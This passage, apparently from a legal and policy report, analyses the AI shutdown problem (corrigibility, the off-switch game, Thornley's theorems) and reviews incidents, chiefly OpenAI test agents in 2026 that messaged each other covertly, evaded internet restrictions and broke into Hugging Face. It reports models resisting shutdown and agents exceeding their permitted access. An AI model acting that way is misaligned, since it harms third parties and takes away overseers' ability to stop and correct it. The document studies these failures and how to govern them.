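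*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to get round this by counting possible goals. Suppose a system can shut down or move to any of nine other states, each of which it could revisit repeatedly. None of these states came up in training, so training did not settle how the system scores them. If a set of scores makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's score with that of any one of the nine gives a new set that fits the training equally well but makes continuing the better choice, as long as the system values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Each set that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that favour continuing. If all these sets are equally likely, the chance that the system will choose shutdown is at most one in ten.

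Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. Trained systems also apply what they learned in similar situations, so one that obeyed stop requests throughout its training will probably obey in a new setting. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that what holds for most rearrangements of a system's values is weak evidence of how that system will behave. These are good objections to the one-in-ten figure. They are less reassuring about a system that received few stop requests in training, and Thorstad agrees that it would be sensible to include more of these requests.

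In controlled tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, though Thorstad considers this weak evidence about what future systems would do in a catastrophe.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and three colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarises their definition, a corrigible system

1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
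2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
4. preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A robot can meet the first condition and fail the third. If it keeps delivering bins after detecting that the wire to its stop button has broken, it has not resisted anyone, but the button won't work for the next person who presses it.

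Obeying a shutdown command may not be enough. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved only if the expected result for humans is not negative. That result also depends on what the system did before the command and on what happens when it stops.

One early remedy was to compensate the system for shutting down. If the robot expects to earn another 40 points today, its designers give it 40 points when someone presses the button. It then gains nothing by either blocking the button or leaving it alone, so it has a reason not to repair the button's broken wire if the repair would mean even one fewer delivery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this approach makes a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem nine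 years after Soares and his colleagues defined it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a robot that aims only to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the warehouse robot could clear a shelf. Clearing it is worth +10 to the manager if the stock is rubbish and −10 if she still needs it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the stock being rubbish.

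| Robot's choice | Stock is rubbish (0.6) | Manager needs it (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the shelf at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless manager decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the manager control the switch, because she will use it only when clearing the shelf would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot never does worse by deferring than by acting without asking or switching itself off, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

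Real managers make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the stock is rubbish or not. Deferring is then worth

0.6 · 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 · 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the stock is rubbish, clearing the shelf at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05. In this example, the limit is always the robot's own chance of being wrong. The robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

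That would be sensible if the robot's confidence were justified. But suppose it is 95% confident when the true probability is 0.6, and the manager is wrong one time in ten. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it ignores her. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5, so overconfidence has led the robot to bypass a manager whose judgement was better than its own.

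A robot also has more reason to defer when a mistake would do more harm. If wrongly clearing the shelf counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot that was 95% confident would defer to a manager who was wrong up to about 34% of the time. So even a confident robot can have good reason to accept a stop, provided it recognises how bad a mistake could be.

An AI system can also be right to refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a system that can judge a toddler unfit to switch it off could wrongly judge a competent adult the same way.

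Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot very unsure of itself makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could check the stock records, it might do better to disable the switch, look at them, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the particular patterns in the original paper are typically unrealistic.

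The most important assumption is that the robot aims to help the manager, which gives it a reason to consider why she reaches for the switch. A robot that aimed only to deliver bins would have no such reason, because her motives don't affect how many bins it delivers. The game shows why the right aim, combined with some doubt, would make a robot accept a stop, but not how to give a robot that aim.

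### What a system learns from interruptions

A robot that starts out accepting interruptions may learn to avoid them. According to *The Law of Stop*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) shows that a system that learns by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 8 points by taking an indoor route and 10 by crossing the loading dock. Lorries use the dock, so half the time staff make the robot turn back there, and it then earns nothing. The staff don't want the robot to avoid the dock altogether, but it may do so, depending on how it learns.

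A method called Sarsa estimates the value of reaching the dock from what the robot did next. The robot crossed half the time and earned 10, and turned back the other half and earned 0. The estimate settles around 5, so the robot switches to the indoor route. Another method, Q-learning, uses the value of the best action available at the dock, whether or not the robot took it. That action is still crossing, so the estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using the dock.

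Engineers call methods like Q-learning off-policy because these methods can learn about one way of behaving while the robot follows another. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong proved that such methods can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided interruptions are not too frequent. If staff turned the robot back every time, it would never find out that crossing was worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong also found a way to modify Sarsa so that interruptions don't distort what it learns.

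The proof treats an interruption as people briefly taking over the robot's choices. If the software instead records it as a result of the robot's decision to cross, even Q-learning will value crossing at only 5. The result is also about what a system learns from interruptions, not whether it has a reason to prevent them. A system that can plan ahead may work out that it would lose points if it were shut down, even if that has never happened to it.

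Freezing the weights is a simpler way to avoid the learning problem, because interruptions can't change them. An agent with a memory could still record where people tend to stop it, so its deployer might want to keep such records out of its memory.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether anyone can design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise good at its job. He proves three theorems that make this look difficult. The theorems assume fairly ordinary things about the agent, such as that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

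In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't avoid tampering with the button for its own sake.

So a safe agent should have no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that agents will rarely be indifferent. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one, because three in a long run is better than two. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the rest,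 it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. For example, a useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 later. But if a shutdown would prevent it from finding the 101, the same agent will give up 50 facts now to avoid the shutdown.

Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike tampering would help, but that developers could not rely on it alone. They could not tell whether the agent had learned to avoid tampering in general or only the kinds they had penalised, or whether its dislike was strong enough to outweigh an unusually large reward.

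Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the agent new evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish ignoring a request from acting when nobody has made one.

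This shows that the theorems alone do not make resistance inevitable. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where an urgent request to stop would give an agent strong evidence that it should. Ordinary accidents are a harder case. When the warehouse manager suspends a robot because two workers complained, the robot may have thousands of safe trips on record and little evidence that the next one will break an ankle. Even a robot that usually obeys can be dangerous if it refuses to stop in a case like this.

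### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way around the second theorem, which assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four when both runs were short or both were long, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contained.

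Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent this pattern, but people often choose this way.

Suppose the warehouse robot is equally likely to run until noon, delivering 8 bins, or until evening, delivering 20. If it spends time blocking its switch, it will deliver two fewer bins in either case but have a 90% chance of running until evening.

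| | Bins if it stops at noon | Bins if it runs until evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Block the switch | 6 | 18 | 16.8 |

An ordinary robot compares the averages and blocks the switch. Thornley's robot ignores the effect of blocking on how long it will run and compares figures only within the same column. Blocking loses two bins in both columns, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The main attraction of the proposal is that this works even if the robot has a bad goal, so its designers don't have to teach it everything that people care about.

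Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train such an agent in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it learns to choose between them at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple agents.

Some philosophers worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences is easy to exploit. Someone who has mint with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, and then for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

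Thorstad has a more practical objection. In a simple grid, an agent might have two moves, or five if it first steps on a button that extends the run. With five moves it can collect both coins on the grid. Ordinary training teaches it to extend the run, but a neutral agent chooses the short run half the time, and would do so even if the long run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad adds that the measure of usefulness in this research leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length.

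How much usefulness an AI system loses by being neutral about when it is switched off depends on its job. A warehouse that sets its robots' working hours may lose little if the robots are neutral about when they stop. An agent that has to keep a hospital's computers running through the night would be much less useful if it were neutral about whether it kept running until morning. It is also unclear whether a method that works on simple agents would make a large, capable system neutral in every situation it meets.

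### A stop command with absolute priority

Another idea is to make obeying a stop command more important than anything else. *The Law of Stop* describes a December 2025 paper in which Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon prove that an ordinary scale of points cannot express the rule that disobeying such a command is never permissible. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 points, a job worth 2,000 points makes disobeying worthwhile. If the penalty is a million points, a job worth more than that still does. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so they conclude that the stop command must have absolute priority. The agent would consider how well it does its job only when choosing between options that are equally good at obeying the command.

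If the possible rewards have an upper limit, though, a finite penalty can be large enough to deter disobedience. A robot that can earn at most 500 points in its working life will never gain by accepting a certain penalty of 1,000. But the penalty may fail when an action only risks disobedience. If an action has a 1% chance of making the robot miss a stop command, the expected penalty is 10 points, which one good day's deliveries might outweigh.

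Absolute priority has the opposite problem. If reducing the chance of missing a command, even slightly, is worth more than any number of deliveries, the robot might spend the whole day checking its radio. Designers could tell it to ignore chances below one in a million, but then the priority would no longer be absolute.

An agent that always obeys a stop command immediately may stop at a dangerous moment or obey an impostor. *The Law of Stop* notes that Benavoli and his colleagues' solution works only if "the surrounding infrastructure" can bring everything to a safe state. People would still have to provide backups and decide who may give the command.

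Vincent Conitzer goes further and suggests making shutdown the system's main goal. *The Law of Stop* explains that, under his 2026 proposal, a weak system would be unable to reach this goal and would do its assigned work instead, while one powerful enough to escape its controls would switch itself off. The proposal relies on developers not responding by building something stronger. Thornley also doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful.

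### The excuse that nobody could stop it

Suppose a delivery agent ignores a stop command and someone is hurt. If, as its developer says, nobody could have stopped it, then nobody is to blame for failing to stop it. But that does not excuse the developer's decision to release the agent.

Whether the developer was careless depends on what it knew and what it did about it. If its own tests showed the agent ignoring three of 200 stop commands, and it released the agent with no other means of stopping it, it has no excuse. A developer that ran no such tests because it thought resistance far-fetched has little excuse either, since researchers have discussed the problem for years. Thorstad has criticized their arguments, but his criticism does not show that any particular agent will stop when told to.

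A third developer might have found no failures in 3,000 shutdown tests and still given the deployer a separate way to cut off the agent's accounts. If both stops then failed because of a fault nobody could reasonably have found, the developer would have a good excuse. The tests could not rule out rare failures, but the developer had not relied on them alone. If it also had a good enough reason to release the agent, the harm may be nobody's fault, which is possible under the gap view. Under the no-fault view, the injured person would still be paid.

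How much blame the deployer bears depends partly on what the developer told it. If the developer promised a working stop and the deployer used it in time, it would be wrong to blame the deployer. But if the developer warned that the agent might not obey, a deployer that ran it without an outside cut-off shares the blame.

No one has yet shown that any of the proposed remedies works reliably on a large, capable system. It would therefore be unfair to blame a developer merely for not using Thornley's training method or not giving stop commands absolute priority. For the same reason, a developer cannot reasonably rely on its agent's willingness to stop. If it releases the agent without a stop that works regardless of the agent's preferences, it has chosen to risk that nobody will be able to stop the agent, and it should not be able to use that as an excuse afterwards.

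## What happened when AI systems needed to be stopped

A developer that cannot count on its agent to stop willingly has to rely on people and outside controls. For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez studied how often anything had stopped a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003.

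Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop his method. He then gave the reports on the other 1,400 to two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model separately judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

### What stopped the systems

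In 972 of those incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies and other private organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical control inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

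Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

The 80% figure comes from reported incidents, so it does not measure how often stops fail. If the warehouse manager had suspended the robot after Monday's complaints, there would have been no injury to report. The database includes some near misses, but nobody knows how many, and successful stops that attract little attention are less likely to be recorded than public failures. It also contains many recent, visible harms such as deepfakes.

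Much also depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in California ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. He does count Uber's suspension of its tests after the death in Tempe, even though that harm was also over.

### What was missing when nothing stopped them

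Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. A stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases someone had a stop available and didn't use it, and in the other 632 no stop was in place. For 506 of those, he concludes that the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to develop the technology first.

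| Incidents with no stop in place | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only returns an output or reacts | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

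The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two different ways. Perez calls a system "agentic" if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, so a self-driving car counts but automatic emergency braking doesn't. He did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the last row rests on only 35 incidents. The "physical harm" category includes incidents involving chatbots and similar systems, which account for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

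A harmful system can sometimes be stopped even when nobody has the legal authority to order it. American courts went on using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial bias. Neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted its use, though judges were technically able to ignore its scores. On the control view, a court or company that could have stopped using a harmful system is not excused by the fact that nobody could force it to.

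Perez's figures also include 120 incidents involving agentic systems. Something stopped the system in 38 of these, there was no stop in 35, and in the other 47 someone had a stop and didn't use it. Perez does not point this out, but an unused stop was therefore more common than a missing one, which favours the control view. The evidence is not strong, because his rules put many disputed cases in the "unused" group.

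Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of their incidents, compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing an unrelated political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is a clear example of a system trying to avoid being switched off.

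### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on what could have stopped it in only 60%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, since most incidents involved no stop at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two coders agree in a share *a* of cases and would agree by chance in a share *c*, then

κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

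which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, so the findings about what could have stopped the systems are the weaker ones.

Perez settled most disagreements with rules he had registered beforehand, and where no other rule applied, he decided against his own argument. Deciding the doubtful cases the other way would raise the share with no stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, that share was 83%. But two models can make the same mistake, and when Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly hard ones, he changed the coding of five.

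The finding that the missing element was usually authority depends heavily on cases of deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms. Perez's rules count these cases as legal gaps. A platform can delete a fake video once someone reports it, so a duty to delete would help. But platforms cannot reliably screen out such videos beforehand, which is a technical gap.

As a check, Perez reversed 78 disputed cases, which lowered the share missing authority from 80% to 68%. That check is too mild, because both models cited the rule about AI-generated content in 249 of the 506 cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps, the share would fall to about 41%. The figures for agentic systems should change much less, since only five of their 35 cases were legal gaps to begin with.

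### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents that somebody needed to stop happened after Perez's data end. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computers, in an environment that was supposed to be closed and with some safeguards switched off. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

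The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the findings of METR, a research institute that investigated on OpenAI's premises. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, while California says about two and a half. The longer figure may include the preparations, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on July 7 to July 13.

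OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier occasions on which its staff noticed trouble.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using a shared software repository to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
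| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the repository | Took it offline, cancelled their passwords and repaired the weakness; resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity in the research systems | Investigated, and stopped the tests soon afterwards |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8, one day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. It accepts in hindsight that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

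Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security tool raised the alert two days later, with no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

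*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar sequence, based on an OpenAI talk at a security conference, but dates the first contact to July 16. Willison writes that OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked for the passwords to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is less favourable to OpenAI. It states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only days later, after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This omits the July 19 alert, which OpenAI says began the investigation.

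The disagreement is over how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves. Even by its own account, OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended, and it needed information from Hugging Face to do so.

OpenAI then took nine days to find and stop everything. It blocked the test on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model and closely related models. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that it had missed, much as Knight Capital's technician had missed one server.

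OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage. Häggström thinks preserving a model in this kind of case could be reckless, though investigators may need the weights to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic stopped Fable 5 much more quickly in June. The US government ordered the company to shut out foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop*.

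It is harder to tell whether the stop was necessary. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, and disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent statutory process.

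The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but the withdrawal also took a tool away from people who defend against them. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who lost access along with everyone else.

On the control view, whoever orders a stop should also answer for that decision. Losing the model for a few weeks was worth it if the government had good evidence of a serious danger, but the order did more harm than good if the government had evidence only of a narrow technique that other public models made just as easy. The public cannot tell which is true because the government has not explained its reasons.

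It would be unfair to blame the Anthropic staff much for making the stop so wide, because they had very little time and no reliable way to check nationality. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic should have prepared for such an order before the release. Countries often restrict exports of sensitive technology, but an order to sort a chatbot's users by nationality within hours was unusual.

### OpenAI's training pauses

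OpenAI paused training in August and again in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on August 18 that it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

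The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped one training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to September 20, when an agent in that run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether it has done so.

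Some evidence suggests that an earlier pause would have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. The research model had trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11, about two weeks after a team noticed this.

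The freezing argument applies to this real case. OpenAI may first have been at fault when it let a model keep learning in an environment it had reason to think was faulty. As with the warehouse robot, a freeze in July would have come too late.

The later pauses show that OpenAI could stop training, but they do not show that it was careless to continue in June. California courts generally do not accept later precautions as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to take them.

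### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

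According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents, but according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

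The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

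California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both companies, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each deceived customer separately. If it didn't, the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company than the penalty.

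In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta have found their own systems breaking into places they should not have.

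OpenAI may have taken too little care even though other companies have the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most of the industry did the same. If the labs knew about the problem before July, their experience would make the attack easier to foresee. But the shared problem could count against an order that restricted only one lab.

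No court has ruled on the allegations. On November 22, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Who should answer for the attack

The strongest case for blaming OpenAI rests on its decision to resume cyber tests on July 7. That decision comes close to meeting all five conditions for blaming someone who did not stop a system. OpenAI could have kept the tests off, as it showed on July 20. It knew that agents had taken over the repository days earlier, and it had time to think. Keeping the tests off would have caused some delay but probably prevented the attack, and OpenAI was responsible for containing its own agents.

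The agents had just shown that they could find unknown weaknesses, so OpenAI's repair of the one it knew about was a poor reason to expect them not to find another. This undercuts the defence OpenAI could offer, that the next weakness they found was new even to the software's maker. OpenAI also had a tool for reviewing its agents' actions, which flagged many dangerous ones when OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack. OpenAI switches off some safeguards during tests to measure everything a model can do, but a monitor that only alerted staff need not have affected the measurement.

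The June 27 decision is a good test of the misplaced-blame view. Before blaming the on-call staff who advised that the test did not have to stop, an investigator should apply the substitution test and find out what instructions the staff had. If OpenAI had never told them when to stop a test, most of the fault lies with whoever should have written that rule. California has sued the company, not the staff, and blames its internal culture, which people who hold the misplaced-blame view should welcome.

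The gap view gets some support from OpenAI's explanation that the attack came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. Probably nobody could have predicted that sequence. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, so it could foresee that an escaped agent might break into someone else's. That leaves no gap if blame requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm. Even if blame requires more precise knowledge, there might have been a gap in May, but hardly in July, after agents had twice escaped their limits.

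None of this pays Hugging Face for investigating the attack and repairing its systems. California's main financial demands are for penalties and for profits or property that OpenAI gained, so Hugging Face might not be compensated even if the state wins. The EU's new product liability rules would not help Hugging Face either. They protect individuals, and they apply to products that are already on the market or in service, but OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

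On the no-fault view, OpenAI should pay Hugging Face's costs even if a court finds its precautions reasonable. OpenAI chose to run the tests and expected to benefit from them, while Hugging Face had no part in that decision. Many US states apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives, where a company must pay for the damage it causes to its neighbours however careful it was. Extending that rule to tests of AI systems that can attack computers would give developers a reason to build better barriers, though it might also discourage some tests that reveal dangers before a model's release.

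## Who has the legal duty and the power to stop

California is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. No American AI law specified who had to stop the cyber tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, or who could order the company to stop them. Such a law would have to settle who must build a stop mechanism, who must use it, who may order its use, and what happens if they fail to do so. Several older industries have answered most of these questions for their own machines.

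### Chemical plants, driverless cars and trading algorithms

The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to write down which conditions call for an emergency shutdown and to assign the shutdown to qualified operators. Employers must also train those operators, with a refresher at least every three years, and inspect and test the shutdown equipment. Operators at a plant that follows the rule therefore know before an emergency when to shut down and that the decision is theirs. If an employer neglects these duties, the federal workplace safety agency can fine the employer but not the operator. If the agency finds an imminent danger, it has to ask a court to close the plant because it cannot do so itself.

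California's rule for oil refineries goes further by requiring that the operator in charge of a unit have the authority to shut it down over a safety hazard, and by allowing any employee to recommend a shutdown. This helps a worker who can reach the switch but fears a manager's reaction.

In Germany, a driverless car may use public roads only if it has a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off its driving function remotely. The car must then bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. The supervisor must switch off the driving function without delay when the car signals that this is necessary, but does not have to watch the road continuously, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly. If the car injures someone, its keeper normally has to pay even without proof of fault, up to a legal limit, and must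 have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

European Union rules on algorithmic trading address failures like Knight Capital's by requiring investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. A firm's compliance staff must have access to this function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. Trading venues must have a similar function so they can cancel a firm's orders if the firm cannot. Neither function reverses trades that have already gone through.

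### Warning customers and recalling products

A manufacturer often cannot switch off a product it has sold, but it may have a duty to warn the people who use it. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller has this duty when a reasonable seller would give a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk. It must also be able to identify and reach users who probably don't know about the risk, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

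The restatement imposes a much narrower duty to recall. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The usual reason for this limit is cost, since finding and repairing thousands of old machines can be far more expensive than sending a letter. That reason is weak for the warehouse robot, because its maker could restore safer weights on every robot with one update.

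Statutes often impose a legal duty to act. US car makers must report safety defects to the federal road safety agency and fix them free of charge. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in. Four months later, the agency opened an investigation into whether the update worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Even a prompt recall may therefore not remove the danger.

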